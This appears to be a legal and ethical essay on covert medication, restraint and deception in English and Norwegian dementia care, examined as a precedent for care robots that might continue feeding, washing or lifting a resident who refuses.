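# Covert medication and covert care as a precedent for care robots that override refusal

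## What covert medication is, and where care robots come in

Covert medication is the practice of giving a person medicine in disguised form, most often in food or drink, without their knowledge or consent. Care staff use it mainly for people with dementia or severe mental illness who refuse treatment. A survey from 2000, cited in *The Noncompliant Patient in Psychiatry*, found it in 71% of 34 English inpatient and residential settings for people with dementia. In England and Wales, staff may do it only for someone who cannot make the decision, and only with safeguards. Engineers are building robots to feed, lift, wash and dress people who need care, and some of those people will refuse. Covert medication is a natural precedent for these robots because it is one of the few areas where care staff already have detailed rules for going against a refusal.

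### A refused tablet

In an invented but ordinary case, an 84-year-old woman named Margaret has dementia and epilepsy and lives in a care home in England. One morning she turns her head away from the tablet that controls her seizures, and when the carer offers it again she clenches her mouth and pushes the cup aside.

The carer may talk to Margaret about the tablet and try to find out why she doesn't want it, but he may not decide on his own to crush it into her porridge. Under a quick guide for care managers from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues health and social care guidance in England, the next step depends on whether she can decide about her medicines. If she can, her refusal stands. Staff record it, with her reason if she gives one. If she keeps refusing, or the refusal puts her health at risk, they ask the prescriber to review the treatment.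 The prescriber may be able to stop the tablet or find an alternative.

If staff doubt that she can decide, the prescriber or another suitable person assesses her. If the assessor concludes that she can't, the carer still can't decide alone to hide the tablet. The prescriber discusses it at a meeting with care staff, a pharmacist and someone who can represent Margaret's views, such as a daughter or an advocate. They consider whether she could do without the medicine or take it in a different form, and whether giving it without her knowledge would be in her best interests. They also check whether she made an advance decision, which is a refusal of treatment made while she could still decide. In urgent cases, care staff, the prescriber and family or an advocate may decide in a quicker discussion, as long as a formal meeting follows as soon as possible.

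### Covert, open and forced

The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates care services in England, defines covert medication to include medicines that staff hide in food or drink and medicines that they give through a feeding tube without the person's knowledge. Medicine given through a tube has no taste to disguise, so it is covert only because the person does not know about it. The definition does not require the person to have refused. A nurse who hides a tablet in a man's yoghurt because it is quicker is medicating him covertly even if he has never refused anything, and has less excuse than Margaret's carer would have.

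A resident who finds her tablets bitter and asks for them in jam is taking her medicine openly, though the pharmacist still has to check that the jam does not harm the drug. Dementia makes this somewhat less clear. A woman who agreed to the jam on Monday may not know on Thursday that it contains medicine, and on a strict reading she is then taking it without her knowledge. Staff can keep the practice open by telling her each time that her medicine is in the jam.

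Forced treatment differs from covert medication because the patient knows it is happening. When nurses hold her down for an injection, she can keep protesting. Supporters of covert medication argue that hiding a drug is far less intrusive. Whether or not they are right, the difference matters for robots, because a machine that lifts a struggling person has more in common with a forced injection than with hiding a drug in yoghurt.

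Covert care is care other than medicine that staff give without the person's knowledge or under a false account of what they are doing. For example, a carer might falsely tell Margaret that the doctor is on his way so that she will let him wash her. Distraction is different because it doesn't require telling the person anything false. In *Non-Verbal Communication in Nursing Home Settings*, one member of staff describes a resident who dislikes personal care. Staff give him a drink and something to eat, set out the washing things slowly so that he can see them, and put on classical music, which may calm him without deceiving him. Another describes leaving residents for ten minutes because "they soon forget", which is closer to deception but still honest.

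A sedative given before personal care can be classified in more than one way. *Barriers and Facilitators Concerning Involuntary Oral Care for Individuals with Dementia* treats sedation as a form of involuntary care that makes it possible to provide oral care to people who resist it. If the person knows about the sedative, the care is involuntary but not covert. If a nurse stirs it into the person's tea without telling them, the sedative is covert medication, and any washing they are too drowsy to notice is covert care.

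"Resistance" here means any verbal or physical refusal, such as stiffening, gripping the bed rail, shouting or hitting. Whether such acts amount to a "no" is disputed. *How do family carers and care-home staff manage refusals* explains that "refusal of care" implies a deliberate act, and that some researchers prefer to treat the same behaviour as meaningful communication provoked by the care itself. On either view, the behaviour carries information, and a good carer stops to work out what it means.

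### Capacity and the five principles

Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision when it has to be made. Under English law, a person lacks capacity if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it, or communicate a choice. Capacity can vary with the decision and the time of day. Margaret may be unable to weigh what happens if she stops her epilepsy tablets but still able to decide that she does not want a bath. She may also be clearer in the morning than in the evening.

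Section 1 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 contains five principles, which in plain words come to this:

1. Assume that a person can decide until someone establishes that she cannot. A diagnosis of dementia does not establish it.
2. Take all practicable steps to help her decide before concluding that she can't. The official notes to the Mental Capacity Act 2005 give as examples a setting in which she is comfortable and an expert who helps her to express her views.
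3. Do not treat a choice as proof of incapacity merely because it is unwise.
4. Whatever you do or decide for a person who lacks capacity, do it in her best interests.
5. Before acting, consider whether some less restrictive way would serve the purpose as effectively.

The fifth principle, which people often overstate, requires carers to consider the less restrictive option but not always to take it. CQC is stricter about covert medication, which must be the least restrictive option after staff have tried all the others. Section 5 of the Act protects a carer who acts on these principles, in effect as if the person had consented, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *Section 5 Article* (2022). Section 6 adds conditions for restraint.

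CQC regards covert administration as likely to be necessary or appropriate only when a person actively refuses a medicine, she lacks the capacity to understand the consequences of refusing, and the medicine is essential to her health and wellbeing. Margaret's case could meet all three conditions. It would fail if she were dozing at breakfast and had refused nothing, or if the tablet were a vitamin she could do without. Staff have to make the case for each medicine separately, so a resident's refusal of one tablet out of six does not justify hiding all six in her food. Even when the conditions are met, NICE's *Quality statement 6* reserves the practice for "exceptional circumstances" and requires a best-interests meeting and a written management plan for how staff will give the medicine and when they will review it. Scrutiny from outside the home also protects some residents.

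### What care robots can do in late 2026

Most robots now in care homes do not handle residents' bodies. At Shenzhen Nursing Home, they deliver necessities, fold clothes, play chess and lead tai chi, according to Global Times' *How large is China's companion robot market?* Robots that do touch people tend to have a single job. Chen reports in *Robôs cuidadores* that Chinese care institutions use one to clean bedridden residents after a bowel movement. Its scoop-shaped attachment detects the waste, washes the skin and dries it with air. The Korea Times' *Next-gen robots step in to assist Korea's elderly and disabled* (2026) describes a showcase in Seoul where companies displayed a portable feeding unit, a capsule-like shower chair, a sliding transfer system and a bed that shifts the sleeper's posture.

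Humanoid robots are meant to do more. APPSO's *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅* (2026), a Chinese trade press article, lists models from the Shenzhen company Zuowei Technology for toileting, bathing, feeding, transfers and dressing, and mentions care-home pilots of similar products. These are intended uses, and performance can fall short of them. In a Tokyo field test reported in 快科技's *倒水手抖、拎不起水壶！日本护理机器人首测翻车* (2026), a humanoid called D1 followed spoken instructions and handed over objects, but its arm shook too much to pour a drink properly.

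Feeding is the most mature of the physical tasks. Obi, a table-top arm that brings food to the mouth, is a commercial product. FEAST, a research system, lets diners set their preferences by speech or text and invent their own gestures to control it. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) reports that FEAST's designers tried it for five days at home with two people, and lists cost and complexity among the remaining barriers. *WAFFLE* (2025) times bites by using wearable sensors to convert head movement, chewing and speech into commands for the robot to go or stop. The same sensors might also register when a diner turns away and stays turned away.

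Automatic pill dispensers that release a pre-packed dose at a set hour have long existed, but the person still has to swallow the pill. The robot that Chen saw doing its rounds in Jiangsu gives alerts about medication times but does not give out medicines. A robot that gave hidden medicine would probably be an ordinary feeding robot serving yoghurt with a crushed tablet in it, which would need no new engineering.

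Robots that dress, wash and lift people are still largely at the research stage. In *Dressing in Motion* (2026), an industrial arm pulls a sleeve onto a seated volunteer and adjusts its path as the volunteer moves. In an earlier experiment, *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (2025), participants rated the force, the comfort and whether the robot "was robust to my arm motion". This robustness helps a volunteer who wants the sleeve on, but it would also keep the robot dressing a resident who is trying to pull her arm out.

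Washing raises the same difficulty more literally. In *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing*, Lakshmipathy, King and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that today's systems lack the safety and reliability that bathing requires. They recorded three clinicians washing six healthy volunteers aged 22 to 31 and reproduced the movements with a soft robotic hand on a mannequin. The controller moves the hand towards the body when pressure drops below the recorded level and away when pressure exceeds it. This maintains contact with a mannequin, but if a resident shrank back, the same rule would apparently send the hand after her. *PrioriTouch* (2025) partly addresses this by holding contact force under each user's comfort limits. Its bed-bathing trial involved eight people without visible mobility limitations. But Margaret may object to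 being touched at all, even gently and within her comfort limits.

In *Into My Arms*, Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first transfer from bed to wheelchair by a humanoid robot with no human intervention. Their robot, AIREC, moved a 15 kg mannequin by replaying a trajectory from simulation, without adjusting to what happened during the transfer, and some attempts failed. Its shoulder motors are too weak to lift a 50 kg person, and the team cannot guarantee that a small change in conditions won't cause an unsafe movement.

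Their simulation bears more directly on refusal. To imitate spasms and tremors, they struck the model's chest at random with forces of 300 to 500 newtons. This training produced a firmer carry, with one hand over the left shoulder and the body close to the robot's torso, although the reward had no term for a tighter grip. A firmer hold makes sense during a spasm, when the alternative may be a fall, but a robot can't tell from a sudden force on the chest alone whether the person is having a spasm or struggling.

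Nobody appears to have reported a robot, on sale or in a laboratory, that continues care when a person refuses it. Some designs ask the person first. AP's *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes Stretch 4, a wheeled robot that a University of New Hampshire laboratory is piloting with a man who has dementia. The robot asks him a yes-or-no question before it starts an exercise session. But there is no settled way for a care robot's software to treat refusal. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) divides a caregiving robot's rules into hard constraints that it must never violate, such as keeping a minimum distance from a person, and soft constraints that it may relax, which include the user's preferences. If a designer treated Margaret's refusal as a preference, the robot could override it.

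### Three cases

In the delivery case, a robot gives a hidden medicine that people have already authorised. Margaret's prescriber, pharmacist and family have met and agreed a plan to hide the medicine in her yoghurt, and a feeding robot lifts the spoon in place of a carer. The decision to deceive her was made beforehand, but the meal still requires judgement. She may be lucid that morning, in which case the plan does not apply, or she may eat only half the yoghurt or ask what is in it.

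In the resistance case, a robot continues open physical care, such as washing or lifting, while the resident resists. Nothing is hidden, so the law on restraint is more relevant than the guidance on covert medicines. One care worker interviewed for *Designing for Caregiving* (2022) thought that a robot should hold off when a resident is distressed and help her calm down first. That is good advice before a lift begins, but it is harder to follow halfway through.

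In the pretext case, a robot misleads the resident to gain her cooperation. It falsely tells Margaret that her daughter is coming and would like to see her in a clean blouse. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (2023) already discusses whether such machines should tell "white lies" to limit distress. Much of the procedure for covert medication would not apply here, because there is no drug for a pharmacist to check and perhaps no force either.

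The safeguards for covert medication all rely on a person at the bedside who can notice a refusal, doubt the plan and stop. The question is which of them would still work in each of these cases if a robot took that person's place.

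## What English law allows: hiding a medicine and using force

No English statute deals specifically with covert medication. In Doughty Street Chambers' *Covert medication of persons lacking capacity*, the barrister Aswini Weereratne points out that the Mental Capacity Act 2005 contains no express power to medicate people covertly. Giving someone medicine without consent is a battery, the civil wrong of interfering with another person's body, and may also be a crime. Section 5 of the Act provides a defence, which section 6 narrows for anyone who uses restraint. A carer who stirs a crushed tablet into Margaret's yoghurt relies on the same part of the Act, which does not mention deception, as nurses who hold her still for an injection.

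### Section 5, step by step

Section 5 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* covers acts "in connection with the care or treatment of another person". Under the *Mental Capacity Act Code of Practice*, the official guidance from 2007, these words have their ordinary meaning and can include washing, dressing, help with eating, medication and blood tests. To gain the protection, a carer has to do the following:

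1. Before acting, he takes reasonable steps to find out whether the person can make this decision.
2. While acting, he reasonably believes that she can't.
3. While acting, he also reasonably believes that the act is in her best interests, which he works out using a checklist in section 4.

Section 5 gives a carer who does all this the same protection as the person's valid consent would. It does not excuse a nurse who carelessly puts a double dose in the porridge, just as a patient's consent to an operation does not excuse a surgeon who botches it.

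What counts as reasonable depends on who is acting. The *Code of Practice* expects more skill of a doctor than of a care assistant, who needs no formal assessment of capacity before helping someone into a cardigan. The assistant might explain to the resident that she can go out if she gets dressed and will have to stay in if she doesn't, and judge from her response whether she understands. But the assistant needs objective reasons for her conclusion, and has to show what steps she took if someone challenges it.

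If the care planning included an assessment of capacity, staff may also generally assume that the acts in the plan are in the resident's best interests. The Code's example is a nursing home resident, also called Margaret, whose doctor has found that she cannot consent to most of her plan. Her care assistant may rely on that finding, but must explain each act to Margaret and check whether she can consent to it at the time. If the assistant thinks she can, the assistant must stop until Margaret agrees.

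Covert medication fits this instruction awkwardly, because a carer can't explain that the yoghurt contains a tablet and still hide it. She can still offer the tablet openly first. Weereratne describes a young woman, known in the courts as A, whose carers offered her a hormone tablet every day and gave it covertly when she declined, as she always did. A carer can also talk to the resident about other things and notice whether she is thinking unusually clearly that morning. Neither is quite the check the Code describes, but without one of them the carer's belief would rest entirely on an assessment that may be months old.

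Section 5 protects each carer separately for each act, and it does not put anyone in charge of the person. The Code gives the example of Mr Rose, who has dementia. His sister cooks for him, a nurse dresses his pressure sore and a friend takes him to the park. Each of them needs their own grounds for believing that he can't consent and that the help is in his interests.

### When care becomes restraint

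Under section 6 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a carer restrains a person if he uses or threatens force to do something she resists, or if he restricts her liberty of movement, whether or not she resists. The Act's official notes give the examples of pulling someone away from a road, fastening a seat belt and giving a sedative so that treatment can go ahead. As well as satisfying section 5, a carer who intends to restrain someone must reasonably believe that the restraint is necessary to prevent harm to her, and the restraint must be proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm.

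The harm must be to the person herself. The Code rules out restraint that merely makes a task easier, so staff cannot hold someone down to keep to a bath rota. The section does not cover harm to other people, but the common law provides a separate defence in that case, according to the *Care Planning Tool*, guidance from Care England, which represents care providers.

The Code allows physical force. In one of its examples, Derek, a man with learning disabilities, begins to behave in a challenging way, and his doctor suspects a hormone imbalance. When the doctor attempts a blood test, Derek tries to fight him off. The doctor may still have Derek restrained for the test, even though the result could be negative, because an untreated imbalance could get worse and the restraint is brief.

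According to the notes, the restraint must also diminish if the risk of harm diminishes. A carer therefore has to keep reassessing whether it is proportionate. Suppose Margaret has soiled herself and the skin at the base of her spine has broken. Leaving her could cause an infection, so a carer might be justified in holding her hand away for the minute it takes to clean the wound. Once the skin is clean, most of the danger has gone. Continuing to hold her hand away to wash her hair would probably fail both conditions.

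It is not always obvious which contact counts as restraint. *Law and Guidance in relation to restraint*, a paper from the London barristers' chambers 39 Essex Chambers, describes an 88-year-old woman with vascular dementia who lashed out during personal care. Her carers "blocked" her blows, and the parties disagreed about whether this was restraint. The judge accepted that the care plan should record every physical intervention, whether or not it counted as restraint. The same rule would be useful for robots, since an engineer could easily describe deflecting a blow as collision avoidance.

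Most hidden medicines are not restraint, because nobody uses force and a medicine such as an epilepsy tablet leaves Margaret as free to move as before. Hidden sedatives are different. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Covert medication and deprivation of liberty* discusses a 92-year-old woman whose care home covertly gave her promethazine and then diazepam, both sedating. Care England treats any medicine prescribed to alter mood or reduce aggression as restraint. This may go further than the wording of section 6, which depends on force or restricted movement, but it is a sensible working rule for a care home. Staff who hide a sedative in Margaret's tea before her bath should expect to have to meet the conditions of section 6, even if they use no force.

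### What closes the route

A valid and applicable advance decision takes priority over section 5. If Margaret made one refusing a particular drug, staff who know of it can't hide that drug in her food. The Code protects staff who did not know about the decision, or who were not satisfied that it was valid and fitted the circumstances. Advance decisions apply only to treatment, so Margaret could not use one to refuse a wash by a machine. If she put that wish in writing, it would still count for a good deal when others worked out her best interests.

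An attorney whom the resident appointed while she had capacity, or a court-appointed deputy, can also block covert medication. Section 5 does not cover an act that conflicts with a decision within that person's authority. If Margaret gave her daughter a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare, the daughter's refusal blocks the hidden tablet. A doctor who thinks the refusal is wrong can take the dispute to the Court of Protection, which makes decisions about people who lack capacity. In the meantime, he may give life-sustaining treatment or do what he reasonably believes necessary to prevent a serious deterioration. A daughter without such an appointment has a right to be heard at the meeting but cannot veto the decision.

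The Mental Health Act 1983 lets doctors treat detained patients without their consent, but only for mental disorder. Courts have read this broadly enough to include the consequences of a disorder, such as self-starvation, but not an unrelated physical illness. In *An NHS Trust v XB & Ors*, Mrs Justice Theis considered the case of a man who refused tablets for life-threatening high blood pressure. Although he had paranoid schizophrenia, the hospital trust that wanted to medicate him covertly applied under the Mental Capacity Act. A similar difficulty arose over force in *An NHS Trust v A* (2015), reported by ICLR. A hospital wanted to restrain a detained patient to investigate his physical disorder, and the court had to consider whether it could authorise this.

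Section 28 of the Mental Capacity Act prevents staff from relying on that Act to give a detained patient psychiatric treatment that the Mental Health Act regulates. One patient's antipsychotic and blood-pressure tablet may therefore come under different statutes. A lawyer writing in the New Law Journal argues that covertly medicating detained patients is almost always unlawful, since the Mental Health Act already permits open treatment without consent and so leaves little need for concealment. The argument is good for antipsychotics but weaker for a blood-pressure tablet, which the Mental Health Act does not let anyone impose. Most care home residents are not detained under the Mental Health Act, so sections 5 and 6 of the Mental Capacity Act govern all their medicines.

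### What Article 8 adds

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, which includes control over one's own body. A public authority may interfere with this right only where the law provides for it and the interference is necessary for an aim such as protecting health. Doughty Street Chambers reports that English courts treat covert medication as a serious interference that needs strict justification. Care England calls it a "serious breach" of Article 8 even when it is in the person's best interests, but this wording is loose, because a properly justified interference is not a breach.

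In practice, Article 8 requires stronger reasons for the decision. Protection under section 5 depends on what the carer believed and whether the belief was reasonable, whereas Article 8 requires the interference itself to be justified, so it matters whether staff looked for alternatives, consulted the right people and kept checking. Section 5 might therefore protect a care assistant who follows a poor plan in good faith, even if the body responsible for the plan has infringed Margaret's rights. Article 8 also applies to physical care given openly, so nobody can avoid it by choosing force over deception.

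Its importance has probably grown. Restraint that amounts to a deprivation of liberty needs separate authorisation, but in June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled its broad 2014 test for what counts as one (Royal College of Psychiatrists, *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West*, 2026). According to the law firm Clyde & Co's *Rethinking "Liberty"* (2026), the court named Article 8 and the Mental Capacity Act among the protections that remain for vulnerable people.

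### Hiding and forcing compared

Much of the argument for treating covert medication as a precedent depends on how similar these two ways of overriding a refusal really are.

| | Hiding a medicine | Using force |
|---|---|---|
| Does the person know? | No, and the method usually fails once she finds out | Yes |
| Does refusal continue during the act? | Not visibly, because she eats the yoghurt | Usually, in words or by struggling |
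| Physical risk | Mainly from the drug and from changing its form | Bruises, falls and fright, plus any risk from the treatment |
| Can carers stop? | They can take the bowl away, but can't undo what she has swallowed | They can let go at once, unless she is in mid-air |
| What does the permission cover? | A named medicine, given repeatedly under a plan | A particular restraint, while it stays necessary and proportionate |

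Hiding a medicine, as in the first column, removes the signs of refusal but not the refusal itself. A would have refused her tablet at any meal if she had known it was there. Without those signs, the carer loses the best means of noticing that something has changed. A person who struggles gives her carers constant evidence about whether to go on. The conditions in section 6 are therefore workable for a human carer, who can feel an arm relax and loosen his grip.

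Force can also do harm without causing physical injury. 39 Essex Chambers describes how the Metropolitan Police restrained an autistic boy after removing him from a swimming pool. He was not physically injured, but the experience traumatised him and made his epileptic seizures worse. The courts held that the police had acted unlawfully.

Hospitals have not always regarded hiding a medicine as gentler than using force. Wheeler's *Covert treatment* (2016) retells a case from the 1990s in which a doctor put haloperidol, an antipsychotic, into the tea of a strong 91-year-old man who was threatening him with a walking frame. The regulators accepted that the doctor had acted lawfully, but the hospital's governors still sought a formal undertaking that he would not do it again. Wheeler wonders whether they would have preferred staff to hold the patient down and inject him. Legally, the doctor would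 need more justification for the injection, because section 6 would apply.

### Where the robot cases fall

Section 5 is enough for a feeding robot to deliver an authorised hidden medicine as long as Margaret is eating willingly. It is no longer enough if she closes her mouth and the arm keeps pressing the spoon against her lips, because the robot is then using force to do something she resists, which a plan for hiding a tablet does not authorise. The robot also restrains her if its arm confines her to her chair until she has finished, even if she sits still, because restricting someone's movement counts as restraint whether or not they resist. If the hidden medicine is a sedative, section 6 applies from the first spoonful.

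If a robot keeps washing or lifting Margaret while she resists, section 6 applies as soon as it uses force to continue. Whether that force is justified then depends on the harm that stopping would cause. An ordinary morning wash could nearly always wait, though cleaning broken skin might not. Stopping a lift is more dangerous, since letting go of her halfway between bed and wheelchair may injure her badly. Holding her firmly for those few seconds could well be necessary, but only until the robot can put her down safely, which will often mean lowering her back onto the bed she did not want to leave. The risk of a fall does not justify completing the transfer merely because that was the robot's task.

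When a robot tells Margaret that her daughter is coming so that she will change her blouse, it uses no force and does not restrict her movement. Section 5 therefore governs the care, and the closest authority is a case about medicine. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Deceiving in the name of best interests* describes a woman, AB, who contracted HIV in 2000 and willingly accepted treatment until her mental health collapsed in 2008. In 2016 the Court of Protection approved a plan to give her the drugs by active deception, in which staff would lie to her as well as keep silent. Mental Health Law Online's *Re AB* (2016) records that Mr Justice Mostyn thought it debatable whether there was much moral difference between lying and keeping silent, but stressed how unusual the plan was.

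The barrister Alex Ruck Keene warns that the facts of the case are too particular to give much practical guidance. The case does show that a lie is not automatically outside the Act. But AB had a serious illness, and a judge had examined the plan. A clean blouse is a much smaller benefit than treatment for a serious illness, and a robot that routinely told such lies would be very different from AB's case. If Margaret has capacity to decide about her clothes, section 5 does not apply, and the only defence left is a consent she gave because the machine misled her.

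### Does permission to hide a tablet help to justify physical care?

English law allows a patient's refusal of tablets to be overridden if she can't make the decision herself and the treatment matters enough. Supporters of robots that override refusal could argue that if this is acceptable for a drug, which stays in her body for hours, it should also be acceptable for a wash that takes ten minutes.

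Permission under the Act is tied to a particular decision, so the law does not work like this. The people who approve hiding Margaret's tablet consider whether she can decide about that tablet and whether she needs it. They do not consider whether she can decide about washing, or whether force is necessary and proportionate, since nobody proposes to use any. Staff often choose to hide a medicine partly because they think that holding the person down every day would be worse.

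Mostyn's approval of deceiving AB did not extend to forcing her. Under his order, if she learned the truth and began to resist actively, her treatment had to go back to the court. He said that forced administration would then be "a very difficult decision", because it would happen every day, unlike the one-off treatments that the court normally considers.

His point about daily treatment is a particular problem for care robots. The Code's example of lawful force is Derek's single blood test, whereas washing, dressing and feeding recur every day for years. The cumulative effect of a little force each morning would not show in any single episode. Section 6 plainly can allow force in personal care, but a robot's operator would have to make the case under that section for the particular wash or lift. The hidden tablet would not strengthen that case. At most, a finding that a medicine is essential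 would help to show that Margaret would come to harm without it.

### Whose reasonable belief?

Section 5 protects "a person" who holds certain beliefs when doing the act. A robot is not a person in law, and its software's assessment of Margaret's capacity does not count as a belief under the section. In English statutes "person" can include a company, so the company that runs the home might claim the protection, but its belief would have to come from people who work for it. If a robot is alone with Margaret, there are a few people whose belief could count.

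The engineer who programmed the robot has never met Margaret and can't have a reasonable belief about her capacity this morning. The team that wrote her care plan knows her, but under the Code a plan is a starting point that the carer has to check at each act. The carer who starts the robot is the most plausible person to hold the belief that section 5 requires. If she talks to Margaret, finds her as confused as usual, sets down the yoghurt and stays nearby, she probably satisfies section 5 much as she would by feeding Margaret herself. If she starts a twenty-minute wash and leaves the room, her belief is sound at the start but may be out of date within five minutes.

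Police officers are a useful comparison because they often have to act on somebody else's assessment. Under the College of Policing's *Mental capacity*, officers who are the only professionals present are accountable for the lawfulness of what they do. If restraint is necessary, they must first decide whether they are comfortable that it is lawful and proportionate, even when another professional has requested it.

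Section 6 requires a belief that this particular act is necessary, and a rule written in advance supports only a belief about acts of that type. Suppose that staff have watched Margaret for a year and know that she always fights when they clean her, and that her skin breaks down if they don't. An operator might argue that staff can form the necessary belief in advance by writing down exactly when force is necessary and how much, and that a robot could apply the rule more consistently than a tired carer at the end of a night shift. This is a serious argument, and human carers already follow written plans for restraint. But a carer also looks at Margaret and forms a belief about whether force is necessary this time. An unattended robot's sensors might register that today's struggling is different, because she has a broken wrist, for example, but no person would know it while the act was going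 on.

A company that decides months beforehand how its robot will respond to a struggle also loses the excuse of urgency. In the swimming pool case, the police argued that the courts should judge them by the standards of a fast-moving situation. The Court of Appeal accepted that an emergency can change what is reasonable, but found that the officers could have consulted the boy's carers before touching him. The company has enough time to consult, and a court could reasonably expect more of it.

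English courts do not appear to have decided this point. Under the current wording, a carer who is watching, in the room or perhaps by video, and who can stop the machine would have a fair claim to the protection. It is hard to identify anyone who would have such a claim if the robot used force against Margaret while nobody was watching.

### Norway's single procedure

Norway does not divide the law this way. Chapter 4A of its Patients' and Users' Rights Act, in force since 2009, governs health care for people aged 16 or over who lack the capacity to consent and who resist the care. Health care there includes nursing and personal care, so Margaret's epilepsy tablet and her wash would both come under the chapter. A separate mental health statute covers treatment of mental disorder without consent.

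The procedure begins when a patient resists care. Staff must first try to build her trust, unless this is clearly pointless. If she keeps resisting, or staff know that she very probably will, the professional responsible for her care may decide to override her, but only if leaving the care undone could seriously damage her health, the care is necessary, and the measures are proportionate to the need. Overriding her must also clearly be the best solution for her overall, taking into account how strongly she resists and whether she may soon recover her capacity.

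The chapter then permits care by force or by other measures that get round her resistance. It doesn't mention hidden medicines, but the second category is broad enough to include a tablet hidden in yoghurt. Hiding and forcing must therefore pass the same test, whereas in England the conditions of section 6 don't apply to a hidden tablet. Each measure must still be necessary and proportionate in its own right, so a Norwegian decision to hide a tablet doesn't also permit washing someone by force. For a serious intervention, the responsible professional must also consult another qualified colleague. Entering the body, using prescription medicines and strong resistance all make an intervention more serious, so hiding a prescription drug would often qualify.

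A decision lasts for a year at most. The county governor, a state supervisor outside the care home, receives a copy, and the patient or her family can complain to that office. If nobody complains and the care continues, the governor must review after three months whether it is still needed. Sections 5 and 6 have no equivalent rules. An English carer could hold Margaret's hands during every morning wash and, unless some other regime applied, no outside body would automatically be told.

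In 2019 a government-appointed committee proposed merging chapter 4A and Norway's separate rules on mental illness and intellectual disability into one statute on limiting coercion. Parliament had not enacted it by 2024.

Chapter 4A would settle one difficulty with robots, because a named professional must make the decision to override and answer for it. But it would not settle the difficulty at the bedside. The Norwegian Act defines health care as something health personnel carry out, so a machine could act under the chapter only as somebody's tool. Staff must also assess the care continuously and stop it as soon as the conditions no longer hold, which they can't do if nobody is watching the wash.

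## Why people refuse, and what must be tried first

Before staff in England consider hiding Margaret's tablet, CQC expects them to carry out a functional assessment, which means trying to understand why she refuses it, and to look for other ways of giving her the medicine.

### What a refusal can mean

Many reasons for refusing medication have little to do with dementia. The tablet may be bitter or too big for Margaret to swallow comfortably, or her mouth may hurt. The tablet may make her dizzy, and she may have learned to dislike it without being able to say why. She may have a religious objection to the gelatine in a capsule, or she may suspect that someone is poisoning her, and these call for very different responses. The carer may also have come when she was half asleep and wanted her breakfast.

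PrescQIPP's *Care homes* (2017), guidance from a community interest company that advises the NHS on prescribing, suggests steps for a carer to follow when a resident occasionally refuses medicine. The carer first asks why she doesn't want it. He then checks that she knows what it is for and what could happen without it, and reminds her if she doesn't. After a short wait, he offers it again. If she still refuses, he notes anything that might explain the refusal, such as nausea.

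How long Margaret's carer can wait depends on the drug. PrescQIPP lists insulin and Parkinson's medicines among those that staff must give on time. Epilepsy medicines are on a separate list. Staff must not miss a dose, because that can cause a seizure, but a delay is not critical. The carer can therefore let Margaret eat and come back after breakfast, provided that her next dose isn't due within a few hours.

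### Changing the medicine or stopping it

If she keeps refusing and the missed doses put her health at risk, the GP and care staff share what they have noticed and tried. They consider a different drug, dose, form or schedule. A liquid may help someone who struggles to swallow, and some residents will take a tablet in jam when they know it is there. NICE also wants the home, the prescriber and the pharmacist to agree the best time for each medicine with the resident, and to avoid busy times.

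They should also ask whether she needs the medicine at all. Under the 2017 guidance, stopping a medicine such as a statin may be appropriate in some circumstances. PrescQIPP's *Covert administration of medication* (2020) goes further and recommends considering this as a first-line approach. A statin lowers the risk of heart attacks over years, which may matter little to a frail woman of 84, and stopping it removes any reason to deceive her. Margaret's epilepsy tablet is harder to stop, but the prescriber can still ask whether another drug would suit her better. Staff might drop a useful medicine because the resident who refuses it is hard work, so the prescriber has to base the decision on what the medicine does for her.

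### Refusals in two Melbourne homes

*Medication refusal in residential aged care homes* (Garratt, Tolton and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews in Australia about what happens when residents refuse medication. The researchers interviewed ten care workers, seven of them registered nurses, along with nine residents and seven relatives. They recruited at two Melbourne homes and through a national dementia organisation, then sorted the interviews into themes. Such a study can show what staff do and how they explain it, but not how often they do it.

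The workers met refusals every day, and some were easy to understand. One man skipped his diuretic, which makes people urinate more, when he was going out. A woman in dementia care refused tablets, and the worker offering them thought it was probably because the woman didn't know her. Another resident had refused a medicine from agency staff because it wasn't hers. Her refusal prevented a medication error, but staff couldn't have relied on her to catch it if the tablet had been hidden in her yoghurt.

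Staff usually began by explaining what the medicine was for, in terms they thought the resident would understand, hoping to persuade her as well as inform her. If that failed, they commonly offered the medicine up to three times, perhaps with food or through a colleague. Some bargained, asking the resident to take the blood thinner but letting her skip the paracetamol. One worker described telling residents that a relative had paid for the medicine and it would be a shame to waste it. Workers also commonly described crushing medicines into yoghurt, tea or juice.

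Offering medication again after a refusal is good practice, and PrescQIPP recommends it. The workers' better reason for doing so was to give the resident time to reconsider. Their other reason was that she might have forgotten refusing. A carer on a medicines round has time for only a few attempts, but a robot could offer the same tablet every ten minutes until Margaret gave in, so someone would have to limit its attempts.

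In the interviews, staff spoke of residents' "cognition" or "mental status", but Garratt and colleagues could not tell whether staff used their workarounds only on people who lacked capacity or on anyone who refused. Some workers said that a relative or doctor should approve hidden medicine. It was not clear whether they obtained approval once or after each refusal, or whether anyone noted it on the medication chart.

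The study's findings are also limited because it excluded people with severe dementia, who are among the most likely to receive hidden medicine. The residents who had refused medicines said that staff respected their decision, but a resident who had swallowed a hidden tablet would not have known to mention it.

### What one refusal proves

The workers tended to describe residents as either fully able to decide or not able at all. One of the study's themes is "Competent to say yes, but not to say no". Workers don't question a resident's capacity while she takes all her medication, but they treat her first refusal as a symptom.

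If Margaret refuses a tablet on Tuesday, that shows only that she didn't want it then. People with full capacity also refuse tablets, sometimes for good reasons such as a day out, so her refusal doesn't prove that she lacks capacity. It is also a mistake to treat one refusal as a settled objection and stop offering the tablet. She may have felt sick that morning or disliked being given it by a stranger, and she could miss a medicine she would have taken the next day. Staff need to look for a pattern, which requires records. Garratt and colleagues cite earlier research in which between 52% and 99% of refusals had no note of how or why they happened.

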